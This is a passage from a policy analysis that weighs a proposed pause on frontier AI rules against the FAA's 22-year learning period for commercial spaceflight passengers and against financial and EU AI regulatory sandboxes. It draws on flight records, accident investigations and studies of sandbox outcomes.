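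Insurance would be harder. The state frontier laws treat an incident as a catastrophe at $1 billion in damage, so the $500 million cap would leave at least half of such a loss uncovered. Insurers have little past data on AI disasters and might refuse to cover them or charge very high premiums. The government could promise to pay the excess, as it may for rockets, but then taxpayers would be subsidizing some of the richest companies in the world.

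A restricted test would suit some firms better than others. The FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* treat substantial compliance resources, or a supervisor who could answer a firm's questions, as reasons against admitting it. A small company building a financial product on someone else's model might qualify, while a frontier developer with a large legal department probably would not. A restricted test of a frontier model would mainly be meant to protect outsiders, so the regulator would have to judge applicants by how well they could contain the model.

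The exit plan would cause the sharpest conflict. Nobody can recall published weights, so firms could not publish them during a model's test, and perhaps not afterward for the most dangerous models. Thierer wants more room for open-source developers and would probably reject this condition. Congress could reduce the conflict by applying the condition only to models above a set capability level, which most open-source projects would not reach.

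Advance review would be the most burdensome requirement. Under its current rules, the FAA has 180 days to decide on a launch license, and some companies have complained that they spend years in discussions before they can apply. By June 2025 it had issued eight licenses under these rules and had missed the deadline for two of them. AI developers release new models every few months, so a similar delay could keep a model off the market until it was nearly out of date. Reviewers would need enough staff to work much faster, or the review would have to run alongside development.

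A pause with all these safeguards would postpone much less than its supporters want. It would delay detailed design rules meant to protect adult users, which are close to what Congress postponed for spaceflight passengers in 2004. Most of the frontier safety rules now in dispute would go ahead.

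## What the spaceflight learning period taught

Congress postponed rules for spaceflight passengers in 2004 because it thought nobody knew enough to write good ones. The postponement has lasted 22 years and produced less knowledge than its supporters hoped. Companies have learned to fly people in several very different vehicles without a passenger dying. But they have made few flights and kept most of what they learned to themselves, and neither Congress nor the FAA decided what they needed to learn before rules could begin.

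### Sixty flights

Scaled Composites, a small aircraft maker, flew SpaceShipOne five times in 2004 with one pilot on board each time. No US company put a person on a rocket again for more than eight years. The learning period was originally due to end in 2012, when those five flights were still the only commercial experience the FAA could have used to write passenger rules. This is the best argument that Congress was right to extend the period the first time.

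Regular flights came much later. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted four commercial operations with people on board in 2018, one each in 2019 and 2020, 11 in 2021, nine in 2022 and 12 in 2023. GAO counts launches and reentries as operations, so an orbital trip can count twice.

The FAA's *U.S. Human Space Flight Safety Record* (2025) is the official tally and covers flights up to December 20, 2025. Its figures for commercial vehicles, below, count a person once for each flight.

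| Vehicle | Company | Destination | Flights | People carried | Catastrophic failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceShipOne | Scaled Composites | Edge of space | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| SpaceShipTwo | Virgin Galactic | Edge of space | 20 | 77 | 1 |
| New Shepard | Blue Origin | Edge of space | 16 | 92 | 0 |
| Dragon | SpaceX | Orbit | 18 | 68 | 0 |
| Starliner | Boeing | Orbit | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | | 60 | 244 | 1 |

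The same record stood at 30 flights in October 2022, according to *Assessing the Readiness for Human Commercial Spaceflight Safety Regulations* (Ligor, Miller and colleagues, 2023). Congress had asked for this independent review, by the research organization RAND Corporation, of whether the industry was ready for rules. The total then doubled in a little over three years.

Short trips to the edge of space then became rare again. Virgin Galactic retired its last SpaceShipTwo in June 2024 to build a new model, and Blue Origin announced in January 2026 that it would pause New Shepard flights for at least two years.

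No tourist or government astronaut had died on a commercial flight by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a death count leaves out some serious problems. In 2024, Starliner had thruster failures and helium leaks while carrying two NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. NASA brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home months later in a Dragon. The FAA counts the Starliner flight as one without a catastrophic failure.

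### What the flight record can prove

In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service calculated that one of 36 commercial suborbital flights (those that reach space but not orbit), or 2.8%, had ended in a catastrophic failure, which the FAA defines as one that kills or seriously injures someone on board. US airlines had fewer than 0.15 accidents per 100,000 scheduled flights in 2023.

The comparison clearly shows that spaceflight is far more dangerous than flying by airline, but the 2.8% figure is very uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true risks that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 0.1% to 15%, or from one in a thousand to one in seven. By December 2025 the record was one failure in 41 flights, and the interval had narrowed only slightly, to between 0.06% and 13%.

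These figures also combine three different vehicles. New Shepard flew people 16 times without a catastrophic failure. Even if its true risk were 1 in 27 per flight, ten times the limit NASA sets for vehicles that carry its astronauts, it would have had a 55% chance of completing all 16 flights safely.

NASA's limit is a 1-in-270 chance of losing the crew on each flight. A vehicle exactly at that limit has a (269/270)^*n* chance of completing *n* flights without losing a crew, which falls below 5% at 808 flights. So a company would need 808 flights without a loss to show, with 95% confidence, that its vehicle was safer than NASA's limit. That would take about 67 years at 12 flights a year, or 85 years at the whole industry's pace since October 2022, about 9.5 flights a year. If the company lost one crew, it would need about 1,280 flights in total.

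No company will fly the same design for that long. NASA flew the Space Shuttle 135 times over 30 years and lost two orbiters, and even that record is consistent with a loss rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 5% per flight.

NASA gets around this with its design analysis, in which companies estimate how likely each part is to fail and what would happen if it did. These estimates depend heavily on their assumptions, but NASA gets them before anyone flies. If the FAA had wanted to write rules in 2012, it could have used the same method.

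The small numbers are a problem for regulators too. COMSTAC, a panel of industry advisers to the FAA, has argued that new rules must account for this "lack of statistical significance". The panel has a point, because the FAA must compare the costs and benefits of any rule it proposes. With no passenger deaths so far, the agency can't use past accidents to estimate how many passengers' lives a rule would save.

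A clean record would be even weaker evidence about the risk of an AI catastrophe. If the three years of Frazier's proposed pause passed without one, that record alone would be compatible, at the same 95% standard, with a risk as high as 63% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they have to base that view on something other than the clean record. A learning period can teach lawmakers at most how systems fail and which precautions work, not how likely rare disasters are.

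### The SpaceShipTwo crash

SpaceShipTwo broke up over the Mojave Desert during a test flight on October 31, 2014, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. Pilots could fold the vehicle's tail upward to slow its fall back through the atmosphere. The copilot should have unlocked the tail at 1.4 times the speed of sound, when the air would hold it in place, but he unlocked it at about 0.8 times. The air forced the tail up and tore the vehicle apart.

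The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, put the main responsibility on Scaled Composites, the company testing the vehicle for Virgin Galactic. Scaled's designers had not considered that one mistake by a trained pilot could destroy the vehicle, and they had built in nothing to prevent it.

The NTSB also criticized the FAA for waiving the human error analysis that the rules required for experimental flights, without checking whether the company's other precautions were good enough. Some FAA staff told investigators that the agency had filtered out their technical questions when these did not directly concern public safety. Under the learning period the FAA had no general power to regulate crew safety, so it had little reason to press such questions. If it had asked them, it might have learned about the weakness before the crash.

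The NTSB sent the FAA eight recommendations. According to Ligor and colleagues, by April 2023 the NTSB had closed three after an acceptable response and one after an unfavorable response, while four remained open. The recommendations led the FAA to revise its waiver and inspection procedures. They also led to a new committee on commercial spaceflight at ASTM International, a body that publishes technical standards.

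The crash met the legal exception that would have allowed the FAA to write a rule to protect people on board, but the FAA wrote none. The Congressional Research Service points out that the NTSB had not asked for one. In 2017 the FAA also said it would be "imprudent" to judge future licensed vehicles by the test program of a single experimental one.

The exception was probably also too narrow to help much, since it covers only a feature or practice that contributed to the accident. No other company had a folding tail, and Virgin Galactic fitted a device that stops pilots from unlocking its tail too early, so a rule on folding tails would have changed almost nothing. The more useful lesson was that no single human error should be able to destroy a crewed vehicle, but a general rule requiring this would have been hard to fit within the exception. The ASTM committee later published a standard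 on how well suborbital vehicles with people on board should tolerate failures, but companies don't have to follow it.

### The New Shepard failure

A New Shepard rocket carrying experiments and no people failed about a minute after launch on September 12, 2022. The capsule's escape motor pulled it clear, and it landed under parachutes. Blue Origin reported in March 2023 that an engine nozzle had broken because it ran hotter than the company's engineers had calculated, after they had changed its cooling system. The FAA closed the case in September 2023 and required 21 corrective actions, including a redesign of engine parts. Blue Origin next flew people in May 2024.

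The investigation worked well in several respects. It found the cause, the company had to fix it before flying again, and the accident had tested the escape system in a real emergency. None of this depended on the learning period. To protect the public, the FAA requires every licensed operator to have a plan for investigating accidents, which it approves in advance. The plan must cover steps such as preserving wreckage, interviewing witnesses and identifying the likely cause.

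The FAA's process for investigating accidents has weaknesses, according to GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2023). The FAA can investigate an accident itself or let the company do so under its supervision. In every case where it was the lead agency, the FAA had let the company investigate. It had no written criteria for choosing and had never evaluated whether the approach worked. Some of the people GAO interviewed doubted that companies could credibly investigate their own failures. The FAA agreed to write criteria and evaluate the approach.

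The auditors also found that 50 of the 433 commercial launches between 2000 and January 2023 had involved a mishap, yet there was no formal system for sharing the lessons. The NTSB had recommended one, but the FAA's earlier attempts to create it had failed.

Because nobody was on board, the New Shepard failure did not count as an event that would let the FAA write a passenger rule, and the official tally of flights with people does not include it. Blue Origin learned a great deal about passenger safety from the failure, but how much anyone else learned depended on what the company and the FAA chose to publish.

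The spaceflight learning period is a useful model for AI in one respect. A duty to investigate failures produced better information than anything else during that period, and it did so when nobody was hurt. The three state frontier laws mostly leave out such failures.

### What stayed inside the companies

Ligor and colleagues had to judge how far companies had adopted common safety standards. They couldn't examine any company's practices directly because the companies treat this information as proprietary. One government official told them that some companies gave passengers "extensive training" but didn't know what it included.

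The airlines have a system for sharing safety reports voluntarily, and the FAA had hoped for something similar in spaceflight. FAA's *U.S. Department of Transportation Evaluation of Commercial Human Space Flight Activities*, its 2023 report to Congress, acknowledged that the industry had no appetite for one and passed on three reasons:

- Federal law protects the safety data that airlines share voluntarily, but it has no such safeguard for spaceflight companies.
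- A company that reports a problem could lose income or investors.
- One company's expensive lesson could give a competitor an advantage.

Congress could remove the first obstacle with a short law. The other two come from competition, so a voluntary system would probably still miss the most embarrassing and expensive failures. One of RAND's interviewees added that reports are harder to keep anonymous than in aviation because the industry has so few companies. Engineers take some knowledge with them when they change jobs, which may well make vehicles safer, but a regulator can't base a rule on it.

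Congress expected voluntary consensus standards, which companies agree on through bodies such as ASTM, to fill part of the gap. In 2015 it told the FAA to help the industry develop them. The FAA later counted 35 standards published between 2019 and 2021 that could apply to human spaceflight, but most were about other things, such as handling rocket propellant. GAO's *Commercial Space Transportation* (2024) found that before October 2023 the ASTM committee had published only one new standard specific to the safety of people on board. The committee published three more that autumn. The FAA does not collect information on which standards companies use, and its advisers thought companies used them very little.

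Several things slowed the work on standards. The FAA noted that experienced engineers are scarce, and that their employers would rather have them design vehicles than sit on committees. It also argued that the lack of regulation was a cause, because there were no required results for the standards to meet. Some operators told GAO that the FAA had contributed little to the committee's drafts.

RAND's interviewees also said the FAA would take a complete set of standards as a sign that the industry was ready for regulation, so companies that did not want regulation had a reason to go slowly. There is no proof that any company did this on purpose. Still, Congress had made the end of the learning period depend on work by the companies that benefited from waiting. An AI law could easily repeat this mistake if its learning period ended only once developers agreed on how to test models, because they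 could delay agreeing.

### Indicators without targets

Congress also asked the FAA in 2015 to identify measures that might show when the industry and the government were ready for new safety arrangements. In 2017 the FAA proposed indicators in eight areas. The list below gives the rough status of each area by 2023.

| Area | Position in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Why people fly | Mostly for adventure, plus NASA astronauts on missions |
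| Size and complexity of the industry | Three operators, all launching people from the United States |
| Safety | One fatal accident, in 2014 |
| Voluntary safety reporting | No industry-wide system |
| Voluntary consensus standards | Some published; no agreed set for passenger safety |
| Compliance with standards | No outside checks |
| FAA's authority | Suspended by the learning period |
| FAA's expertise | Growing, but short of staff |

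The FAA attached no target to any indicator. It wrote that the indicators were not pass/fail tests and would give Congress "maximum flexibility". Several people told RAND that the vagueness may have been deliberate. Most of those involved seemed to have little interest in committing in advance to numbers that would trigger regulation. One indicator was whether the learning period was still in force, so the FAA could not fully meet its own criteria until Congress had ended that period.

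In 2019 the FAA concluded that no part of human spaceflight was ready for new safety arrangements that might include regulation. Only three licensed flights had carried people by then. One company had made all three, and everyone on board was crew. By its 2023 report, the FAA believed that both it and the industry were ready. Three companies had by then made 18 licensed launches with people on board.

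The change is understandable, but most of it was in the first few rows of the table. In the same report, the FAA admitted that the industry had no reporting system and that its standards were "not as advanced as expected". The companies on COMSTAC asked how the agency had used the indicators to reach its conclusion. The Congressional Research Service quotes them as saying the industry would be ready only when flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades". Without targets for the indicators, neither side can be shown to be wrong.

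A committee that the FAA set up in 2023 to advise on future rules sided with the companies. Its members included spaceflight operators, training firms, medical researchers and safety experts. In April 2025, the committee reported that the industry was still in an early phase and that it saw no "urgent need for a new safety framework". According to the Congressional Research Service, it also disputed the charge that standards were late, suggesting that their pace matched the industry's minimal growth and how much companies still had to learn.

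This explanation is reasonable, since three companies flying very different vehicles have little to standardize. The committee included companies that would have to pay for new rules, which is a reason for caution, though those companies also know the vehicles best. The committee's argument does not explain the missing reports, because companies with different designs can still tell each other about defects such as a cracked nozzle.

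The committee recommended replacing the FAA's indicators with better ones. Most of the people RAND interviewed rejected the idea that the industry was either ready for regulation or not, and thought some kinds of rule might be suitable sooner than others. Several saw data reporting as a reasonable place to start, along with performance-based standards for fire suppression, emergency exits and crew restraints, but thought it too early to prescribe how companies should design vehicles. In the RAND report, Ligor and colleagues recommended letting the learning period end and giving the FAA more money, but didn't name any particular rule to adopt.

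RAND's approach would also help with AI. The question of whether anyone knows enough to regulate frontier models is too broad to answer, but a legislature can much more easily judge whether it knows enough to require reports of stolen model weights.

### The regulator was waiting too

The FAA did some preparation, but the learning period itself limited how much it could do. FAA officials told GAO that they could not hire people for duties the agency did not yet have the legal power to carry out. They also gave priority to work within their current authority, since nobody knew when the learning period would really end.

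The FAA published recommended practices for the safety of people on board in 2014, partly as a starting point for future rules, and took nine years to update them. Between 2010 and 2021, the agency's main university research program spent about $2.1 million of its $14.2 million total on human spaceflight safety. The agency finally tried to recruit ten specialists in 2023 and had filled five of the positions by February 2024.

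Some of this was ordinary bureaucratic trouble. The FAA's space office had fewer staff than its budget allowed in eight of the nine years before GAO's audit, partly because private companies compete for the same people. But the shortage has since become an argument for waiting longer. Industry advisers have said that the FAA may not have the resources to regulate passenger safety, and the 2025 committee raised similar concerns. The FAA is not solely to blame for the shortage, because the learning period discouraged it from hiring.

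The FAA gained knowledge it would need to write rules, but more slowly than if preparing them had been someone's main job. Its 2023 guidance drew on experience from commercial flights and addressed gaps in the 2014 version, which had not covered subjects such as docking in orbit and trips longer than two weeks. FAA staff also gained experience by working with NASA on flights to the space station.

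### Did the wait pay off?

Supporters of the learning period can point to three companies that flew tourists without a passenger death, one in a winged craft, one in a suborbital capsule and one in an orbital capsule. All seven operators that GAO interviewed described safety steps they took or planned beyond what the law required, such as backup landing systems and cameras to watch how people move around the cabin. One said that deaths on a flight could hurt the whole space tourism industry, which gives every company a business reason to be careful.

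Some evidence also suggests that early rules would have become outdated. New Shepard flies without a pilot, so the FAA had to decide that its 2006 crew requirements, including the pilot's certificate, did not apply. COMSTAC complains that the pilot rule is too prescriptive because most spacecraft now fly mainly on autopilot. The FAA resolved the New Shepard problem fairly easily, but detailed passenger rules written in 2006 would probably have contained many more such requirements.

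The flight record doesn't show that the lack of rules made the flights safe or the companies inventive. SpaceX developed the crewed Dragon under NASA's detailed safety requirements because NASA was its main customer. It then used largely the same evidence to satisfy the FAA and generally applied NASA's standards on later commercial flights. Dragon carried people into orbit 18 times. The two suborbital vehicles, which had no such customer, had one fatal crash and one lost rocket between them. There were too few flights to prove that strict requirements made Dragon safer, but the requirements clearly didn't stop SpaceX from building it.

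The learning period gave companies room to develop, which was part of its purpose, but it did much less to give the government a basis for rules. Ligor and colleagues did not find that the moratorium itself had helped to produce standards, useful indicators or readiness for regulation. If the FAA wrote passenger rules now, it would rely mainly on engineering analysis and NASA's experience, much of which already existed in 2004.

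Waiting longer is unlikely to change this unless someone is required to collect the evidence. When Congress last extended the period, in December 2024, it did not require new reports or updates to the old ones, according to the Congressional Research Service. The next year the FAA abolished COMSTAC, and the committee advising on future rules disbanded after it reported. That left the agency with no formal body to bring it the industry's advice, and it still had none in November 2026.

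## What financial sandboxes showed

Regulators could be expected to learn more from financial sandboxes than the FAA did from its learning period, because they approve the plan for each test, assign an official to follow it and receive a written report at the end. After ten years, there is decent evidence about how the firms fared but much less about how their customers did. Researchers can also trace very little regulation to what the tests revealed.

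Other governments copied the UK's scheme quickly. By 2020 there were 73 financial technology sandboxes in 57 countries, according to the World Bank's *Four years and counting*. More than half dated from 2018 and 2019, when the UK sandbox was two or three years old. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020), the review behind that count, confirmed that sandboxes can bring benefits. It also warned that extra administrative work and a lack of resources could outweigh those benefits, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

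### The first firms in the UK sandbox

Of the 50 firms that the FCA accepted in its first two rounds, 41 had tested a product or were testing one by October 2017. The other nine never started, in some cases because they could not agree on terms with a partner company. In the first round, 75% of the accepted firms completed their tests. About 90% of those, or about two-thirds of all the firms accepted in that round, went on toward a wider launch.

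Many firms learned from the tests, and about a third of those in the first round changed their business model significantly before launching. One firm found out at low cost that too few customers wanted its product, and used its exit plan to close the test.

The FCA learned most about obstacles to new firms. It saw banks refuse accounts to sandbox firms, apparently as a blanket policy toward certain kinds of business, and some firms could not run their tests as planned. It also found that start-ups had similar trouble qualifying as trading platform operators and as insurers. These findings are useful to a regulator that wants more competition, but they concern the burdens of existing rules rather than the dangers of new products.

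### Did the sandbox help firms or pick good ones?

Sandbox firms have done well by most measures. According to the FCA's *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), six of the 15 start-ups in the first round had raised more than £135 million in total by April 2019, and other companies had bought two. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) repeats a claim that firms which tested successfully in the UK sandbox received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.

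Neither figure shows that the sandbox caused the success. The FCA's entry criteria screen out weak ideas, so the firms it admits would probably do better than others even without its help. Researchers call this the selection problem, and the reliability of a sandbox study depends on how well it handles it.

The FCA compared the firms it accepted into the first round of its sandbox with the applicants it turned down. About two years later, 76% of the accepted firms were still active in the UK, against 57% of the rejected ones. This is fairer than a comparison with the whole industry, since the rejected firms had also wanted to join. But the FCA rejected firms for reasons, such as not being ready, that may also explain why more of them closed. The groups were also so small, with 24 accepted firms and about 45 rejected ones, that a gap this large would appear by chance more than one time in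 ten even if the sandbox made no difference. The FCA wrote that a causal link was "very difficult" to establish.

*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, a 2022 paper by Giulio Cornelli, Sebastian Doerr, Leonardo Gambacorta and Ouarda Merrouche, used a stronger method. It compared how much money firms raised before and after they entered the UK sandbox, and found that entry was associated with an increase of about 15% in the average amount. It also reported that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* cites the same 15% from an independent study, along with a 50% higher chance of raising any money.

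Comparing each firm with its own past controls for fixed advantages, such as talented founders, but not for timing. A start-up often raises money just as its product becomes ready for customers, which is also when the FCA is willing to admit it to the sandbox. Some of the increase in funding might therefore have happened anyway.

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, tried to separate the effect of taking part in the FCA's sandbox from the effect of how the FCA chose firms. They started with the 111 companies that entered the sandbox between 2016 and 2019 and dropped those that were more than seven years old or lacked enough data. They paired each remaining company with a randomly chosen start-up of the same age and industry from a database of high-growth companies. This left 46 pairs for comparing size and 38 for comparing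 fundraising.

Sandbox companies were larger and raised money more often than the companies they were paired with, but both were already true before they entered. They averaged 22 employees against 11, and raised money in 17.4% of quarters against 12.8%. Hellmann and colleagues found no statistically significant change in size or fundraising after entry, with companies raising money in 19.6% of quarters before and 16.2% afterward. The result was similar when the researchers used up to five comparison companies for each sandbox company, and when they compared companies already in the sandbox only with others that would enter later.

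The two studies reach different conclusions about whether taking part in a sandbox helps a firm raise money. Hellmann and colleagues attribute at least some of the difference to how each team built its statistical model. Sample size may also explain part of it. The amounts that companies raised varied so much between quarters that a 15% increase would probably not be detectable among 38 sandbox companies.

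Sample size is a poorer explanation for the disagreement over the 50% increase. Raising a 19.6% chance by half would add almost ten percentage points, but Hellmann and colleagues estimated a fall of 1.4 points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way. The UK sandbox probably picks promising firms, and any further help it gives them is likely smaller than its supporters suggest.

Hellmann and colleagues nevertheless support sandboxes, because they found signs of a benefit to firms outside the sandbox. When a company entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry two quarters and three quarters later, and more of them raised money a year later. A plausible reason is that other firms learned what the FCA would accept. For example, once the FCA had let investors on one crowdfunding platform certify their own knowledge through online tutorials and quizzes, a rival could expect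 it to allow the same.

This finding is more tentative than the one about individual firms. Hellmann and colleagues measured the link at nine points in time, from a year before entry to a year after, so one or two positive results could be luck. Entrepreneurs and the FCA may also have noticed the same promising industries at about the same time.

The FCA could have settled much of this argument by choosing at random among applicants that met its criteria and following both those it accepted and those it rejected. Instead, it said in 2019 that it would collect more information about the firms it supported so it could compare them with similar firms.

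### What happened to customers

Some customers benefited during the tests. One firm used a digital currency to send money from Britain to South Africa in less than an hour, at rates 5% to 50% cheaper than the best alternative. HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tested automatic rules for moving money into savings, and planned the test with the FCA's behavioral economists so that the result would be statistically meaningful. Customers who used the rules saved about 20% more than similar customers outside the trial. Few other tests that the FCA has described were as well designed for learning.

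The FCA has published very little about harm. Its 2017 review reported that every test had followed its standard safeguards, but gave no figures for complaints, refunds or money lost. In 2019 the FCA relied on case studies to show that consumers were better off, and admitted it lacked the evidence to claim that its support made firms treat customers more fairly.

The absence of reported disasters is mildly reassuring, since the press would probably have reported a large loss. It is weak evidence against less visible harms. If 300 customers took part in a test and none had a problem, the true rate of problems could still be as high as 1%. The FCA ran its tests in six-month periods, but a bad pension recommendation may not hurt anyone until retirement. Most of the published follow-up covers whether the firm survived, and a firm can survive for years while selling a poor product.

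The FCA reviewed a sample of recommendations from two firms that offered automated financial advice with help from a separate FCA service. The results were mostly good, but the firms needed to improve how they disclosed costs and charges. A regulator learns much more about customers by sampling a product after launch than by counting surviving firms, but this review covered only two firms.

Governments often promote sandboxes as a way to bring poor people into the financial system. *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?*, by CGAP, a research group that works on access to finance for poor people, covers 12 jurisdictions. Fewer than a quarter of the tests there were explicitly aimed at customers whom banks exclude or serve badly.

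The legal scholar Hilary Allen makes the broadest version of this criticism in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). After a decade of sandboxes, she writes, the evidence suggests that they are good for participating technology firms, but it does not show whether the resulting innovation benefits anyone else or how sandboxes have affected regulation as a whole. Hellmann and colleagues' finding on new start-ups is a partial answer, because more competitors usually help customers. But they measured how many firms appeared and raised money, not whether prices fell or products improved.

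### Did tests change any rules?

The clearest UK example involves the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Of the 135 products the FCA had accepted by April 2019, 52 used a distributed ledger, a database that many computers share and update. The FCA said its work with these firms informed its draft guidance on cryptoassets, published in January 2019. The guidance explained which cryptoassets came under the FCA's existing rules but did not change those rules.

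The FCA also turned some of its private advice to individual firms about automated financial advice into general guidance. This helps companies that never apply to a sandbox, and it probably explains some of the effect that Hellmann and colleagues found. But a learning period has the more ambitious purpose of finding out what the rules should be.

Formal changes seem to be rare elsewhere too. CGAP found only weak evidence of "sandbox-driven regulatory change" in its 12 jurisdictions, although regulators had reported more influence in a survey. That survey was probably CGAP's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019), which it ran with the World Bank. Of the 62 financial regulators they approached, 31 responded. Regulators that were proud of their sandboxes may have been more likely to reply, and all of them were judging their own work.

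CGAP acknowledges that sandboxes may influence regulators informally, such as by changing how they interpret an old rule, or may take longer to show results. Both are plausible. Officials who have spent six months watching a firm test automated advice will understand the next such firm better, even if they publish nothing.

Sandbox tests seldom lead to new rules, partly because the regulator can waive a rule that gets in one firm's way and leave it in place for everyone else. The firm then has little reason to press for a general change. Firms also design their tests largely to find out whether customers want the product, which is not what a rule-maker most needs to know.

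Firms in a sandbox also differ from the rest of the market, as the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen notes in applying Allen's criticisms to AI. They volunteered for close supervision, and the regulator selected them. The regulator may therefore learn how careful firms behave under supervision but little about careless firms, which are the main reason for having rules.

The lessons from sandboxes still have some value, but they are expensive. Running a sandbox can cost more than $1 million, according to CGAP's summary of the survey, and each one usually handles only a few firms at a time.

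### Schemes with few takers

The UK sandbox is the best-known success, yet it nearly stopped admitting firms for a while. The FCA (2026) released these figures in reply to a freedom of information request:

| Period | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–5 (2016–2019) | 375 | 131 | 35% |
| Rounds 6–7 (2020–2021) | 126 | 35 | 28% |
| After round 7, to December 2022 | 77 | 2 | 3% |
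| 2023 | 51 | 4 | 8% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 52 | 16 | 31% |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 142 | 14 | 10% |

These figures differ slightly from the FCA's earlier ones, which counted 50 acceptances in the first two rounds instead of 55. Some applications were probably still awaiting a decision when the FCA compiled the figures, which would lower the shares in the later rows. Even so, the FCA admitted only six firms in the two and a half years after the seventh round. It could have learned almost nothing about new products from the sandbox during that time, although the sandbox was officially open. The total over ten years is a little over 200 firms.

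Demand has since recovered. According to the FCA's *Theme 4*, applications rose by 173% in the year to March 2026. The FCA also received 132 applications for its new Supercharged Sandbox, which gives firms data, computing power and software for testing AI.

The United States started later and with less success. According to *The Sandbox Paradox*, a law review article, Arizona created the first state sandbox for finance in 2018. Wyoming and Utah followed in 2019, when the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau also adopted one. The bureau had started a program in 2013 to let companies test new disclosure forms on customers, but by 2018 it had not approved a single trial.

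A state sandbox can relax only that state's rules. A firm in Arizona's sandbox must still follow federal law and the laws of every other state where it has customers, so a firm that wants to sell nationwide gains little from a test in one state. The same would be true of a state sandbox for frontier AI. A federal sandbox would avoid this problem, but the bureau's experience suggests that firms may not join even when a national regulator invites them.

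### The EU's AI sandboxes

The European Union has made the most direct attempt to apply regulatory sandboxes to AI. The AI Act requires every member state to set up an AI sandbox or join another country's. A company agrees on a plan with the national authority, then develops or tests an AI system under supervision for a limited time, with real users if appropriate. The company can use the paperwork from the sandbox as evidence that the system complies with the Act.

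Authorities can't fine a company for breaking the Act during the test if it follows their guidance in good faith, but it remains liable for harm to other people. Some critics think this liability will discourage companies from taking part, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). They may be right, but removing the liability would leave people who never chose to take part to bear the losses from a failed test. Small companies can join for free, but they may lack the lawyers to handle the application and supervision.

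The EU has also tried to fix the weakness in learning by requiring national authorities to send its AI Office an annual report on results, incidents and lessons. The EU can use these reports when it revises the rules. If authorities report fully, the EU will have a regular account of what went wrong, which the UK sandbox never published.

There is little to report so far. The Act gave countries until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running. In August 2025 only Spain had one, according to a count by the researcher Deirdre Ahern, cited by Marcelin. Five countries were building theirs, and 16 had announced no plans. The Future of Life Institute had listed Denmark's as operational three months earlier, so the total depends partly on what qualifies as operational. In May 2026, when still only one was running, EU negotiators agreed to move the deadline to August 2027.

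Much of the delay came from the EU. The European Commission was supposed to adopt common rules for the sandboxes, but it didn't publish a draft until December 2025, so countries had to design their schemes and hire staff without knowing the rules. Marcelin also warns that countries will fund their authorities unequally and that companies may choose the least demanding sandbox. If they do, the weakest authority will supervise the most tests, which is bad for safety and for learning.

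Spain's experience is more encouraging. Its sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, the category with the Act's heaviest duties for products. In December 2025 the Spanish AI authority published guidelines based on the sandbox to help other companies comply. Spain's companies and officials were learning to apply the law before its high-risk duties took effect. This is close to what supporters of a learning period want, but it happened under a law that had already set binding duties and a date for them, and the fixed date gave companies a reason to take part.

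The new timetable will make this harder to repeat elsewhere. The first high-risk duties now begin on December 2, 2027, about four months after the new deadline for opening a sandbox. A country that opens its sandbox at the deadline and then runs a six-month test like the UK's will get its first results after those duties have begun.

Member states have meanwhile promised to cooperate more, agreeing on December 4, 2026 to non-binding common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). In *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026), Nikita Divissenko describes the Commission's September proposal for these principles as "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification". That is optimistic, since most countries have not yet met a binding duty to open a sandbox for AI.

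### What carries over to frontier models

A sandbox only makes sense where there are rules to relax. Firms accept the FCA's supervision because they need its permission to sell financial products, and the EU can offer protection from fines because the AI Act allows it to impose them. The US has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, so a federal sandbox for frontier models would have no rules to relax. It could offer developers advice and perhaps some credibility with customers, but the largest developers already have both. Sandboxes are therefore a poor precedent for postponing all binding rules, but a good one for supervised exceptions to existing rules.

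The EU's sandboxes are for AI systems, products such as a program that ranks job applicants. The AI Act regulates the general-purpose models underneath such products separately. Regulators can learn a good deal from twelve high-risk products in Spain about documentation and human oversight in hiring or medicine, but they will learn very little about whether a new frontier model could help someone make a biological weapon.

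Even if a developer put a frontier model into a sandbox, a small test would probably miss the most serious danger. Suppose one user in a million would try to use the model to cause mass deaths. A test with 10,000 ordinary users would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while a release to 100 million people would include about 100. To find the danger, the regulator would have to hire experts to attempt the misuse themselves, which they could do without any customers.

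A small test could still reveal common problems. If an agent deleted files or gave unsafe medical advice for one user in a hundred, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 users would encounter the problem. Developers already find many such faults by releasing a model to a small group first, so a regulator would benefit mainly from seeing the results.

Another difficulty is that sandboxes rely on firms to volunteer. A start-up that joins the FCA's sandbox gets help with a license and may find it easier to attract investors. A frontier developer would get little in return for showing officials an unreleased model, and the least careful developer would have the most reason to stay away. Supporters of a learning period who want sandboxes for frontier models would therefore have to make participation compulsory, which would turn the sandbox into a form of advance review.

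The EU may eventually try something closer to this. According to the law firm CMS, its recent changes to the AI Act provide for an EU-level sandbox, which the AI Office would run from 2028. The Commission proposed that the sandbox cover AI systems the office supervises. Because the office also enforces the duties on general-purpose models, it would be better placed than a national authority to trace a product's failure to the underlying model.

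The FCA's Supercharged Sandbox is a more natural use of sandboxing, because a bank or start-up that builds a financial product on someone else's model still has to follow financial law. Sandboxes are likely to work for many such AI products.

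## What happened when the end dates arrived

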